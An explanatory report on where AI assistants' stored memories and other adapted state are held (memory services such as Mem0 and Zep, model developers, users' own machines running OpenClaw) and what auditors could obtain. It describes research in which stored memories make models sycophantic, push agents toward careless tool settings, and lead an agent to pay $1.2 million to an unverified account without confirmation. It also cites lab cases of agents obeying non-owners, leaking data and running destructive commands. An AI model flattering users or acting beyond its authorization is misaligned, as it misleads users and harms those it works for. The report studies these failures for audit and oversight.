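# AI personalization held by memory services, agent frameworks and users' devices: who could give an auditor access

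## Where an assistant's personalization is stored and who holds it

A personalized AI assistant responds differently to different people because of what it has stored about them. This can be as minor as a liking for short answers or as important as a standing instruction about money. Kumari's *AI memory explained* describes consumer assistants from Apple, Google, OpenAI and Meta that draw on emails, messages, photos and calendars as well as past conversations. Businesses also use personalized assistants to answer customers, write code or keep accounts.

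Much of an assistant's personalization is held by someone other than the company that trained the model. It may be stored on the servers of a specialist supplier or of the business that runs the assistant, or on the user's own laptop or phone. This creates a problem for auditors, the outside parties, private or official, that test AI systems and report on them. The model's developer is the obvious company for an auditor to approach, but it often holds only a small part of what determines how a particular assistant behaves.

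### A fixed model and the state around it

An assistant is built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they usually stay fixed after release. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and concludes that if the weights are fixed, "all adaptation must come from the input". One set of weights also serves millions of users with different histories and, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, has no mechanism for telling them apart. Developers therefore store user-specific information outside the model and add it to the model's input when it seems relevant.

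In this report, "adapted state" means everything stored after a model's release that changes how one deployment of it behaves, including memories, notes, settings, skills (saved procedures that the assistant can reuse) and fine-tuned weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "state" in a similar but wider sense, for any object that outlasts the event that produced it and can affect later reasoning or action. It includes memory entries, workflow rules, caches and adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when loaded with it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds permissions, login credentials and lists of open commitments, which few people would call memories.

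For example, the owner of a small firm might tell her bookkeeping assistant to stop asking her to approve bills. The assistant's store would then contain the rule "do not ask before paying invoices". This rule could do harm only because the assistant also has a credential for the firm's bank account, so an auditor who saw the rule but didn't know about the credential would misjudge the risk.

Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, give an exact form to the idea that stored material changes behaviour. Write π(· | x, r) for the probabilities that a model attaches to its possible responses when it receives a request x and some retrieved text r. Let φ be the stored material and Ret(φ, x) whatever a search of it returns for that request. Then φ has an effect if there is at least one x for which

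π(· | x, Ret(φ, x)) ≠ π(· | x, Ret(∅, x)),

where ∅ is an empty store. One such request is enough. The bookkeeping assistant may answer a question about tax deadlines identically with and without its rule, and a tester who asked only about tax deadlines would conclude that the store made no difference. Their definition of memory also requires that a different model could load the material, which excludes anything that training has written into the weights. Adapted state includes both, because fine-tuning changes π itself.

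### One request, step by step

The model depends on other software to retrieve its memories. An agent framework, the program around the model, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and saves its notes. The framework may rely on a memory service, which is a company or software package that extracts facts from conversations, stores them and returns the relevant ones to whichever model is in use. Mem0 is one such company.

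1. The framework receives the message. The model has not run yet.

2. The framework searches the store. With Mem0 it sends a query and a filter, such as the user's identifier, and Mem0 ranks the stored memories by closeness of meaning, by matching words and by the people or companies they mention. Mem0's *Quickstart* has a small example in which the query "What are my dietary restrictions?" brings back a record with the text "Allergic to nuts", a category, a creation date and a match score of 0.30. The printing firm's invoice brings back the rule about not asking.

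3. The framework assembles the context, which is the full text the model receives for one response. It typically contains the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, some retrieved memories and the new message. Mem0 leaves it to the application to decide which of the returned memories go in, so a memory can exist, and match, and still never reach the model.

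4. The framework calls the model. The model answers with text or with a request to use a tool. Here it requests the payment tool, without a question to the owner, and the framework makes the payment.

5. The framework saves a new note. It sends the exchange to Mem0, where a language model picks out facts worth keeping; Mem0 then removes duplicates and files the rest. By default Mem0 keeps the extracted facts and no transcript. This automatic route only adds: if a user moves from Austin to Seattle, the new fact joins the old one unless the application explicitly updates or deletes it.

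A memory service may not keep the owner's words after extracting a rule from them, which makes it harder to find out later where the rule came from. If the owner said "don't ask me about the stationery" and the extraction turned this into a rule about invoices in general, the service may have no copy of the sentence that would show the rule is too broad.

The parties to this request receive very different shares of it.

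| Party | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the firm | The reply, and any list of memories the product displays | Usually, the assembled context |
| Operator of the framework | The message, the search results, the context, the reply and the new note | Little: its account with the memory service opens the rest of the store |
| Memory service | The query, the exchange sent for saving, and the whole store | Usually, the operator's instructions and the choice of memories for the context |
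| Developer of a hosted model | The context, including the retrieved lines, and the reply | The rest of the store |
| Developer of an open-weight model run locally | Nothing | All of it |

### What the model's developer receives, and for how long

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and the framework reaches it over the internet. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that nothing carries over between requests and the caller sends the full conversation history each time. The developer therefore receives the invoice rule in plain text every time the framework includes it. If the store contains 2,000 memories and the framework passes on five, the developer receives those five and cannot request the others.

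Anthropic's documents give different defaults for how long it keeps prompts and outputs: no retention in *API and data retention*, and automatic deletion within 30 days in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* For Anthropic's most capable models, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires 30 days' retention on every platform, although the data stay with Amazon or Google when a customer reaches the model through their clouds. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example when an automated system flags something, and a log records each access. Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years.

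An auditor could use such records to recover only the lines of an assistant's adapted state that searches returned during the window. The records would repeatedly include a rule that comes up every morning but would probably omit one that matters only at the end of the financial year.

A model developer holds more of the stored data when it also runs the agent framework. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Where a business uses Anthropic's Compliance API, Anthropic also stores transcripts of sessions in apps on users' own machines, by default for six years. With Anthropic's memory tool, however, the model sends requests to read and write memory files that stay in the customer's storage, under the customer's control. Developers don't hold the memory store in many arrangements, but they do in some, so an auditor has to find out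 who holds it in each case.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, may hold none of a user's personalization. Ollama makes a popular program for running such models on one's own computer, and its *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company does not see prompts or data when the model runs locally. Ollama also offers cloud-hosted models, for which it briefly processes prompts and responses on its own servers. An auditor therefore cannot tell where a user's data went just from knowing that the model is open-weight.

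### The same rule in four places

If the bookkeeping assistant uses Mem0's managed platform, the rule is stored in a database on infrastructure that Mem0 manages, alongside a list of numbers that encodes its meaning for search. Mem0 is then the holder, meaning the person or organization whose storage contains the adapted state. If the firm runs Mem0's open-source version instead, it chooses and operates the databases itself. The rule's text is the same, but the firm is now the holder and Mem0 has only supplied the software.

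When a personalization rule is stored in a file on the owner's laptop, no storage supplier is involved. Many agent frameworks use text files in which a model records preferences and procedures for its later sessions. Anyone who can open the file can read the rule, and the owner can change or delete it in a few seconds. If the model is hosted, its developer still receives a copy whenever the framework loads the file into the context, which doesn't happen with a local model.

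A phone could store the same sentence in encrypted form, under a key that never leaves the device. If a technology company keeps a backup of the encrypted file on its servers, that company is also a holder, but it cannot read the file. An auditor who obtained the file from the company would still need the phone and its owner's cooperation to read it.

A rule learned through fine-tuning is stored in the model's weights, not as a sentence an auditor could find. Suppose the firm downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on old correspondence in which invoices went out for payment without a query. This produces an adapter, which is stored on the firm's machine. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains that a model with memory in its weights recalls information without retrieving any outside text. The search in step 2 would therefore return nothing about invoices,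 and the context would contain no rule. Searching the adapter file for the word "invoice" would also fail. To learn whether the rule is there, the auditor would have to give the model some invoices and compare its responses with and without the adapter.

### Why an auditor would want the state

Tests before release ran on a model that had not yet been used by this firm or its owner. Ding and colleagues explain that such tests assume an agent starts each task from nothing. If it does, a clean prompt and properly authorized tool calls are enough to show that it will behave, since the past cannot affect it. That inference fails once a stored record can authorize an action. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly argue that risk builds up over many sessions and that any evaluation of a single moment will miss it. They add that the research so far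 does not show how common such failures are in deployed systems.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated case similar to the invoice rule. A note containing the instruction "do not ask for confirmation", written after a routine clean-up, led an agent to send a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Memory can also change what a system is able to do. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with unchanged weights and an external memory solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

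A developer can test for all this in advance with invented memories, much as Liang and colleagues did with scripted conversations. Such tests show how a model tends to treat a certain kind of note, but they cannot show which notes a given assistant has accumulated or what its framework does with them.

The most convincing test of a particular deployment needs its real memory store. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares two runs in which the same model, with the same settings, answers the same request with and without its memory. A violation counts as memory-induced only if the run with memory is unsafe, the run without it is safe, and the unsafe content traces back to something retrieved. For the bookkeeping assistant, an auditor with access to the model alone could perform only the run without memory.

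### Holding, reading, and having to hand over

Every kind of storage raises three questions: who holds the state, who can read it, and who can be made to keep it and hand it over. These can be three different parties.

Chen, Qin and Lin describe a debate over who holds an assistant's memory. Some people argue that it should belong to the person it describes, and others reply that in practice the platforms that extract it have it. There are more than two possible holders, since the invoice rule could be held by the firm, its memory service, a backup provider or the owner herself.

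Users can't always see what an assistant has stored about them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that asking commercial assistants about single attributes revealed 21.2% more stored information, on average, than their memory settings displayed. Sriram Subramanya, who runs Integra Software Services, told Kumari that the numerical encodings and logs behind personalization are often invisible to users as well. Outside researchers have even less access. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) notes that platforms typically lock such data inside proprietary systems, and that study of ChatGPT's memory used data donations, in which users hand over their own records. This method works with volunteers but doesn't help an auditor examine a firm that doesn't want to be audited.

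To compel access, an auditor generally needs two legal duties. A retention duty obliges someone to keep specified records for a set time, and a disclosure duty obliges someone to give specified records to an entitled party. A disclosure duty alone covers only records that still exist on the day of the request, so the owner of the bookkeeping firm can delete her rule the evening before. Delay can also affect many more people. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, a coalition of state attorneys general negotiated deletion rights and oversight only after the data of millions of people had entered the bankruptcy estate. Chen, Qin and Lin expect the same to happen with personalized memory.

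## A hosted memory service: Mem0, Zep and their competitors

Memory services such as Mem0 and Zep sell to businesses that build assistants. The product usually carries only the business's name, so a person who uses a bookkeeping app may never have heard of the company that stores what the app's assistant has learned about her. InfoQ (2026) lists Mem0 and Zep alongside LangMem, which developers have to host themselves, and Letta, which lets an agent manage its own memory in several tiers. Another competitor, MemOS, has a large following among programmers. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 58,300 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026, compared with 51,400 for Mem0 and 24,300 for Zep.

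A memory service has more influence over an assistant than a company that only stores files does, because the service chooses what to record about a user and what to return later.

### How a conversation becomes a stored fact

Bensal and colleagues divide the work into extraction, retrieval and formatting, which is the step that places memories in the model's context.

Suppose the owner of the small firm tells her bookkeeping assistant, "Stop asking me about the stationery, just pay for it," and the assistant answers that it will still ask about anything over $500. Mem0 used to process such an exchange with two calls to a language model. The first listed possible facts, and the second compared them with existing memories and decided whether to add, update or delete. Mem0 now uses a single call that only adds memories. *Platform*, its guide to the change for hosted-service customers, explains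 that the old method often ignored what the assistant had said, while the new one gives the assistant's statements equal weight. The old method could therefore have kept the owner's wish and lost the $500 limit.

Mem0 stores the result as a short line of text. Its hosted platform also links memories that mention the same person or company and uses these links to rank search results. It no longer returns the links with the results, so an app company that saved every search result would still not have the links.

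Zep stores a graph of facts connecting people, companies and things, and InfoQ describes it as tracking when each fact was true. If the owner allowed payments without approval in March and withdrew the permission in June, the graph can record both dates, which would help an auditor looking into a payment made in May. Mem0 would have two lines of text with their creation dates, and the auditor would have to work out which was in force in May.

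The *Governance* page of Zep's documentation explains that Zep's facts can also retain references to the "episodes", or pieces of source material, from which Zep derived them. An auditor could use such a reference to find the owner's own sentence about stationery. Zep lists Google's Gemini among its suppliers, for extracting and summarizing the data that customers submit. Google may therefore process the owner's words even if the assistant itself runs on another developer's model.

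MemOS attaches more descriptive data to each memory. According to Bensal and colleagues, this includes the period to which the memory applies (its temporal scope). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, add that MemOS manages different types of memory along with their provenance and life cycle. A label giving the source and period of the invoice rule would save an auditor some investigation, as long as the extraction filled it in correctly.

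### How the service chooses what to return

Most services search by meaning, which they encode as lists of numbers. Zhang and colleagues give the usual measure of closeness between a memory's list, v, and the list for the user's new request, q, called cosine similarity:

S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lists' vector lengths, so only their direction affects the score. The service ranks the memories by this score and returns the k highest.

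Mem0 returns ten memories by default and up to 1,000 on request. In its open-source version, matching words or names only reorders memories that the search by meaning has already found. A request containing the word "invoice" can therefore miss a memory with that exact word if the search by meaning doesn't rate the two as close enough.

Zep also has a function for assembling context that builds the search itself, using the four most recent messages as the query. It searches everything in that user's graph, including other conversations and business data, then selects facts, summaries and other items up to a length limit. An auditor who repeated the search with only the owner's last message could get a different result.

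Zhang and colleagues object that a memory can be close in meaning to a request even when it should not influence the answer. For example, a note about someone's illness may resemble a work email closely enough for the search to return it. They call such a memory inadmissible, and they define a failure as an inadmissible memory ranking among the top k results. The score doesn't measure admissibility, so either the model has to detect inadmissible memories or other software has to filter them out.

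### Cloudflare's Agent Memory

Large infrastructure companies have begun to offer the same service. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, announced Agent Memory on 17 April 2026 in *Agents that remember*. The service was still free and in private beta when Cloudflare updated its *Pricing* page on 3 September.

Agent Memory usually receives a conversation at "compaction", when an agent framework shortens the model's context to keep it within limits. The service extracts facts, events, instructions and tasks, removes duplicates and stores the rest. The model can also save a single memory directly. An auditor would find the separate category for instructions useful, because a rule such as "do not ask before paying invoices" affects an assistant's behaviour more than a fact about the owner's city.

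Mem0's search returns the stored lines word for word, while Cloudflare's "recall" operation returns an answer that a language model writes from the stored memories. In Cloudflare's example, a user asks for "pnpm, not npm" (two programs that install software packages), and a later search returns "The user prefers pnpm over npm." The assistant's model reads that sentence, which may not be in the store. An auditor with a complete copy of the memories would therefore not know exactly what the assistant had read unless someone had also kept the generated answers.

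According to a third-party summary, sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Agents that remember* (2026), Cloudflare stores the raw messages alongside the memories extracted from them and runs the extraction on models hosted on its own platform. If that is right, Cloudflare could show an auditor the message a memory came from, which Mem0 could not do by default.

Cloudflare keeps memories in named profiles and encourages teams to share one, so that what one engineer's coding agent learns is available to her colleagues' agents. Cloudflare promises customers that they can export every memory, but an engineer using a shared profile could hardly consent on her colleagues' behalf to giving an auditor their contributions.

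### How memory services change a model's answers

Bensal and colleagues tested whether memory services make models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a user instead of answering correctly. They built a benchmark called MIST from 598 existing questions: 198 in advanced science, 200 in medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which crowd workers had largely agreed.

For each question, a language model invented a user with a plausible mistaken belief that pointed towards a particular wrong answer. Two copies of a model then played the user and the assistant in a conversation of up to four turns each. In the standard version, the user kept the belief while the assistant politely corrected it. In one medical conversation, the user insists that adenine in DNA pairs with uracil rather than thymine, and the assistant explains that this happens in RNA.

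The researchers then put the original question to a model in five ways: alone, after the full conversation, and after a list of memories from each of Mem0, MemOS and Zep. To get the memories, they sent the conversation to each company's hosted service, waited for the extraction to finish and retrieved the result. Each test had its own store, so no memories carried over from one question to another.

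Their main measure, strict sycophancy, counts only questions that the model answered correctly on its own. Let yᵢ be the model's answer to question i under the condition being tested, yᵢ⁰ its answer with no earlier conversation, ŷᵢ the correct answer and yᵢ* the wrong answer that the user's belief supports. The indicator I(·) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

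strict sycophancy = P(yᵢ = yᵢ* | yᵢ⁰ = ŷᵢ) = Σᵢ I(yᵢ = yᵢ*) I(yᵢ⁰ = ŷᵢ) / Σᵢ I(yᵢ⁰ = ŷᵢ).

The metric takes the questions that the model got right unaided and measures how often it switched to the user's mistake. The researchers recorded switches to other wrong answers separately.

These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, averaged over five runs.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Sycophancy, moral | Accuracy, moral | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Accuracy, science and medicine |
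|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.0% | 94.8% | 1.3% | 87.9% |
| Full chat history | 5.7% | 89.7% | 1.1% | 87.9% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 55.7% | 3.5% | 85.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 62.3% | 2.6% | 86.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 78.6% | 3.7% | 85.7% |

Without the conversation or memories, GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly. The full conversation led it to adopt the user's mistaken answer on about 11 of those, and Mem0's memories did so on about 78. With Mem0's memories, its accuracy was 55.7%, little better than guessing, since each question has two options. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 memories and 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per question.

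The effect on science and medicine was much smaller, so the 41.2% shouldn't be read as a general rate of error. A possible explanation is that the model may treat a stored moral view as a preference to respect, because a user's moral outlook seems relevant to a moral question, while a false belief about DNA doesn't seem relevant to a biology question. That would be a poor justification for the model's answers, since the crowd agreed on the moral questions.

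Four other models showed the same pattern. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, sycophancy on the moral questions rose from 1.6% with chat history to 40.2% with Mem0, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. Bensal and colleagues report an increase across all conditions, but the rate rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, service and question set. The exception was MiniMax 2.5 on the science and medical questions, where the rate was 4.9% with MemOS and 5.7% with chat history.

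### Why extraction is the main cause

Bensal and colleagues swapped parts of the process to find the cause. With the same minimal prompt, the sycophancy rate on the moral questions was 12.6% when the model received the full conversation and 27.7% when it received the extracted memories, so the difference comes from the extraction. When they introduced the full conversation with the prompt they normally used for memories, the rate rose from 12.6% to 21.4%. Extraction therefore seems to be the largest cause, as they conclude, but the way an app presents the memories also makes a substantial difference.

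Summaries of the conversation produced about half as much sycophancy as memories did, and the rate hardly depended on how short they were, so shortening alone doesn't explain the damage. The memories tended to lose the assistant's correction. When the researchers replaced an agreeable assistant with a critical one, Zep's sycophancy rate on the moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, while Mem0's barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. A Mem0 memory of the DNA conversation could easily contain the user's belief about uracil without any sign that anyone had disputed it.

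A retraction by the user had a much larger effect. When the user admitted the mistake and restated the correct view, Mem0's rate on the moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% and MemOS's from 31.0% to 5.8%. The assistant was critical both with and without the retraction. The correct view now appeared in the user's own words, where the extraction could find it. Memories also helped when the user had been right from the start. On moral questions that the model had got wrong without memories, those from Mem0 and MemOS moved it to the correct answer about 87% of the time.

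The researchers then tried three repairs on Mem0. A warning in the prompt that memories might contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Relabelling the assistant's turns as the user's, so that the extraction would read them, reduced it to 20.3%. Replacing the extraction with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%. The last two repairs also slightly improved the model's score on a separate test of remembering facts. However, relabelling often led Mem0 to record the mistake and its correction together, as if they were one contradictory opinion held by the user.

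These results call for caution because the conversations are synthetic. The researchers had paid raters judge 50 from each set. A majority of raters found at least partial realism in 90% of the science and medical conversations and 76% of the moral ones, compared with 94% of real chats. But only 38% of the science and medical conversations got a "very realistic" rating from any of the four raters, compared with 96% of the real chats. Each test store also held memories from only one conversation, whereas a real user's store might contain other notes that dilute or reinforce the mistake.

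All four authors work for Writer, a company that sells AI products. Zep's *The Context Lake, deployed your way* lists a customer called "Writer", and Zep did best of the three services on the moral questions. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though it isn't evidence that the results are biased. The authors say they will release their data and code, which would make repeating the tests possible.

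### A change of behaviour without a change of model

A memory service controls two of the parts in Chen, Qin and Lin's definition of memory, the stored material φ and the search Ret that selects from it. Changing either one can change how the assistant responds to the same request, even if the model's weights stay the same. In MIST, GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions ranged from 18.1% to 41.2%, depending only on which memory service it used.

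A service can also make such a change without any decision by its customers. Mem0 dates its new extraction method to April 2026, the month after the MIST tests. It told hosted customers that the change would roll out automatically to all projects, that most of them needed to do nothing, and that anyone who wanted the old behaviour should contact support. The new method stores the assistant's statements as well as the user's, so it may have reduced the problem that Bensal and colleagues found, but only new tests could establish that. Mem0 did not reprocess old memories, so a store in use since 2025 can contain lines written under both methods. An auditor would need to know which method produced a given line.

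Extraction can change what an assistant does as well as what it says. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of personal habits that were irrelevant to their professional tasks. In one case, an agent with a memory that the user likes to skim novels chose a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, the share of critical settings that moved to a worse value ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with such memories, against 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The effect persisted when Mem0 and two other memory systems stored and retrieved the memories. These systems often dropped the personal context and kept a general instruction, so a remark about novels became a preference for speed in everything. The figures are best read as a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios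 to provoke the largest possible effect.

Changes to retrieval can also work in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues wrote MemGate, a small filter that sits between the store and the model and weakens memories that don't suit the request. In a personal agent running on GPT-4o-mini, it cut the rate at which memories leaked into unrelated tasks from 27.0% to 3.5%. It changed neither the model nor the stored memories, so an auditor who inspected both before and after would have found no difference.

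### Whom an auditor would approach

Suppose the owner subscribes to a bookkeeping app whose maker is a customer of a memory service, and the assistant has paid a fraudulent invoice. An auditor wants to see the rule that led to the payment, the conversation the rule came from, and the context the model received at the time of the payment.

The memory service could produce the rule and its dates. Mem0 offers a history for each memory, and Zep may be able to supply the source conversation. But the service may not know which records belong to the owner. Mem0 files memories under identifiers that its customer, the app company, supplies. An identifier can be an arbitrary string of digits, so somebody at the app company would have to match it to a person.

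The service usually couldn't show what the model received or how it replied. Zep's *API logging* says that logs for customers on its two higher plans record the time and type of each request, the function it called, whether it succeeded, how long it took and which key the app used. Zep warns that these logs do not reconstruct a generated answer. Zep's *Audit logging* describes a separate log for enterprise customers, which records actions by the customer's staff in Zep's web dashboard but not requests made by the app. If an employee deleted the owner's records through the dashboard, the deletion should appear in the audit log under the employee's email address. If the app sent the deletion request, the auditor would have to look in the API log, which would identify the sender only by the app's key.

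The app company could give an auditor the most evidence, if it has kept its records. Zep's *Security & Compliance* makes the customer's application responsible for constructing the prompt, choosing which memories go into it and authorizing actions. The app company therefore wrote the instructions around the memories and gave the assistant access to the bank account. It may also have shaped the memories, since Mem0 accepts custom instructions for extracting them. It can list or export the whole store with its own key. But Zep tells customers that they must keep the retrieval results in their own application if they want to trace an answer to its sources. If the app company didn't keep them, the only record of what the model read that morning may be the prompt on the model developer's servers, for as long as the developer keeps it.

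The app company also has the strongest motive to withhold or delete records, because the audit is about its product. An auditor would therefore want a copy from the memory service even if the app company cooperated. Any memory that appeared in only one of the two copies would need an explanation.

The owner could give the auditor as much of her side of the conversation as the app displays, and any export it offers. She could also identify her account and give her consent. She probably couldn't name the memory service, and Bensal and colleagues observe that companies often build memory into products in ways that users don't immediately see. She could let the auditor question her assistant, but each new exchange can add memories to the store and contaminate the evidence. It would be safer to copy her memories into a separate store, as the MIST researchers did with their invented users, and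 run the tests there.

### Hosting, keys and deletion

What the service can give an auditor also depends on where its software runs and who controls the encryption keys. Zep offers three arrangements, and Mem0's open-source version adds a fourth.

| Arrangement | Where the memories sit | Who controls the keys | Who could produce readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep's cloud | Zep | Zep | Zep or the app company |
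| Zep's cloud with the customer's own key | Zep | App company | The app company, or Zep while the key works |
| Zep's software in the customer's own cloud | App company's cloud account | App company | App company |
| Mem0's open-source version | A database that the app company chooses | App company or its database supplier | App company |

In the second arrangement, Zep stores the data, but the customer can make it unreadable. According to Zep's *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)*, the encryption key stays in the customer's Amazon Web Services account, and the customer can withdraw Zep's permission to use it. Zep's computers may then keep a working copy of a derived key for up to an hour, after which the stored data and its backups become unreadable. Zep's staff do not access readable data in routine operation, and they need the customer's approval to investigate a problem. An auditor who served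 a demand on Zep would therefore depend on the cooperation of the customer, which is the company under audit.

The customer mostly decides how long memories last. Mem0 lets customers set an expiry date for each memory, and without one a store grows until someone prunes it. Zep applies whatever retention schedule the customer sets, and also offers a legal hold, which blocks deletion. A hold would preserve the owner's records on Zep's servers, but they would be unreadable if the app company had withdrawn its key.

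When an app company hosts Mem0's software itself, an auditor has no second copy of the memory store to compare with the company's. The company can use the software with any of 25 databases and 18 language model suppliers, or run a model locally. Automatic changes to the hosted service don't reach self-hosted copies, so a company can keep using an old extraction method for years.

Self-hosting makes one part of an audit easier, because the auditor can obtain the exact version of the software, read its code and rerun it on a copy of the store. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted service. The auditor would also need the company's configuration. The open-source version lacks some of the hosted version's ranking features, and without certain optional language packages it searches by meaning alone. Two firms with the same stored memories and the same model could therefore retrieve different ones.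 Bensal and colleagues tested only the hosted services, partly because the providers seemed to have put less effort into maintaining their open-source releases, so the MIST figures may not hold for a self-hosted copy.

### The Agent Memory System Card

An auditor would save time by knowing in advance what a memory service stores, whether it keeps the source conversation and who controls deletion. This information is now scattered across documentation and marketing pages. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and the research institute Mila have drafted a standard document to collect it, called the Agent Memory System Card. Mozilla's *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* presents the card as a counterpart to model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it fails.

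The card opens with an overview of the evidence that the system improves performance and that it keeps information from unauthorized users and applications. The overview also covers how users can inspect, edit and delete memories, control what the system remembers, and export memories to another system, as well as what control they have over where memories are physically stored. Longer sections cover architecture, limitations and maintenance. Mozilla names auditors and regulators among the intended readers. The card gives no overall rating, so readers have to weigh the evidence themselves.

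So far Mozilla has published a template and a completed example for a fictional product, and has asked developers for comments. It also points to HEAMS, an open-source set of tests that providers can use to fill in the card with measurements. If providers included results from a test such as MIST under performance or limitations, buyers could compare services on sycophancy. The cards' usefulness would depend largely on how often providers updated them. For example, a card for Mem0 completed in March 2026 would have described an extraction method that the company replaced in April.

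The card describes a product and contains nothing about any user's adapted state. Even a perfect card for the service behind the bookkeeping app would be the same for every customer. The auditor could learn from it that the service stores instructions, keeps their dates and lets customers export them, but would still have to get the rule about invoices from the service or the app company.

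## An agent on a personal computer: what investigators found in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent framework that people run on their own machines with a model of their choice. They message it through apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and it can send emails, manage a calendar, control a web browser and run commands on the computer. If the small firm's owner used OpenClaw for bookkeeping, she would need neither an app company nor a memory service. The rule "do not ask before paying invoices" would be a line in a text file on her own machine.

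Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, and it quickly became popular. Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger* reports more than 100,000 stars on GitHub and about 2 million visitors to the project's page in one week. OpenClaw also spread in China, where users paired it with local models such as DeepSeek. The Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured open-source agents could lead to cyberattacks and data breaches.

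In *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, Steinberger later announced that he was joining OpenAI, which already sponsored the project, and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation now publishes OpenClaw's releases. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) names Vincent Koc, an early maintainer, as its chief architect. The software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

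OpenClaw changes fast, so any study of its files covers only one version. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major update that changed its memory, skills and security, among other things.

### Comparing a disk before and after each action

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2026 and since revised, Gruber and Hilgert report what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They wanted to know what an examiner could reconstruct from the disk of a computer that had been running OpenClaw. To show why this matters, they cite laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands.

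The researchers studied OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual computer running Debian Linux and read the source code to learn where the program might store data. They then performed a series of actions, including installing the program, setting it up and talking with the agent, and saved a complete image of the disk after each one. To find the traces each action left, they used a program to compare the disk images from before and after it and list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, content or timestamps. They filtered out the changes that an operating system makes by itself, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed.

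For example, when a user asks the agent to "remember this", it adds an entry to a text file named after the day's date. Once researchers have established this in a laboratory, an examiner can go directly to that file on an unfamiliar machine. Gruber and Hilgert also released a tool that collects the files automatically.

Nearly all the relevant files are in a hidden directory called .openclaw. Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five kinds, which they call planes.

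| Kind of evidence | Main sources in the version studied | What it could show about the bookkeeping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | "Thinking" passages in the session transcripts | Whether the model mentioned the rule before it paid |
| Identity and configuration | The settings file openclaw.json and its backups; files describing the agent's character, limits and tools; skills | Which model was running and what it had permission to do |
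| Knowledge and recall | MEMORY.md, USER.md, daily notes and a search index | The rule |
| Communication | Messages in the transcripts, channel settings, files the user sent | What the owner asked for and what she could see |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls in the transcripts, scheduled tasks and their logs | The payment, its time and its result |

The researchers tested the scheme on other systems by applying it to published lists of the traces left by ChatGPT's mobile app and by AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework. Every AI-specific trace fitted into one of the five planes. This is a fairly weak test, because the planes are broad and the researchers did not examine either system themselves, as they acknowledge. The comparison is more useful for revealing gaps in what the earlier study of AutoGen had recovered. That study found no reasoning and no structured record of actions, partly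 because its investigators had not looked for these and partly because AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging.

### What an examiner can recover

Gruber and Hilgert found that session transcripts were the richest source of information. Each transcript contains the user's messages, the model's replies, its requests to use tools and the results. Every entry has an identifier and also records the previous entry's, so an examiner can trace a conversation backwards, for example from a payment. A tool request and its result also share an identifier. When the agent runs a command on the computer, the result may include how long the command took and whether it succeeded. When a session was deleted, this version of OpenClaw kept the transcript and added the word "deleted" and the time to the file's name.

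A transcript can contain much more than the user saw. With some models, including Google's Gemini, OpenClaw's code sends the user only the final text and withholds the thinking passages and tool details. The user might have received the message "All bills are paid" while the transcript listed the account the money went to. An examiner could therefore distinguish what the agent did from what the user had a chance to notice.

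The notes are plain text. OpenClaw automatically places the contents of MEMORY.md in the model's instructions. USER.md contains details the agent has learned about its user, such as a time zone, current projects and preferences. The agent also has instructions to read the two most recent daily notes when a session starts. A rule in MEMORY.md would therefore be in the instructions for every session, but a rule only in a daily note from March would probably have no effect in May unless a search brought it back.

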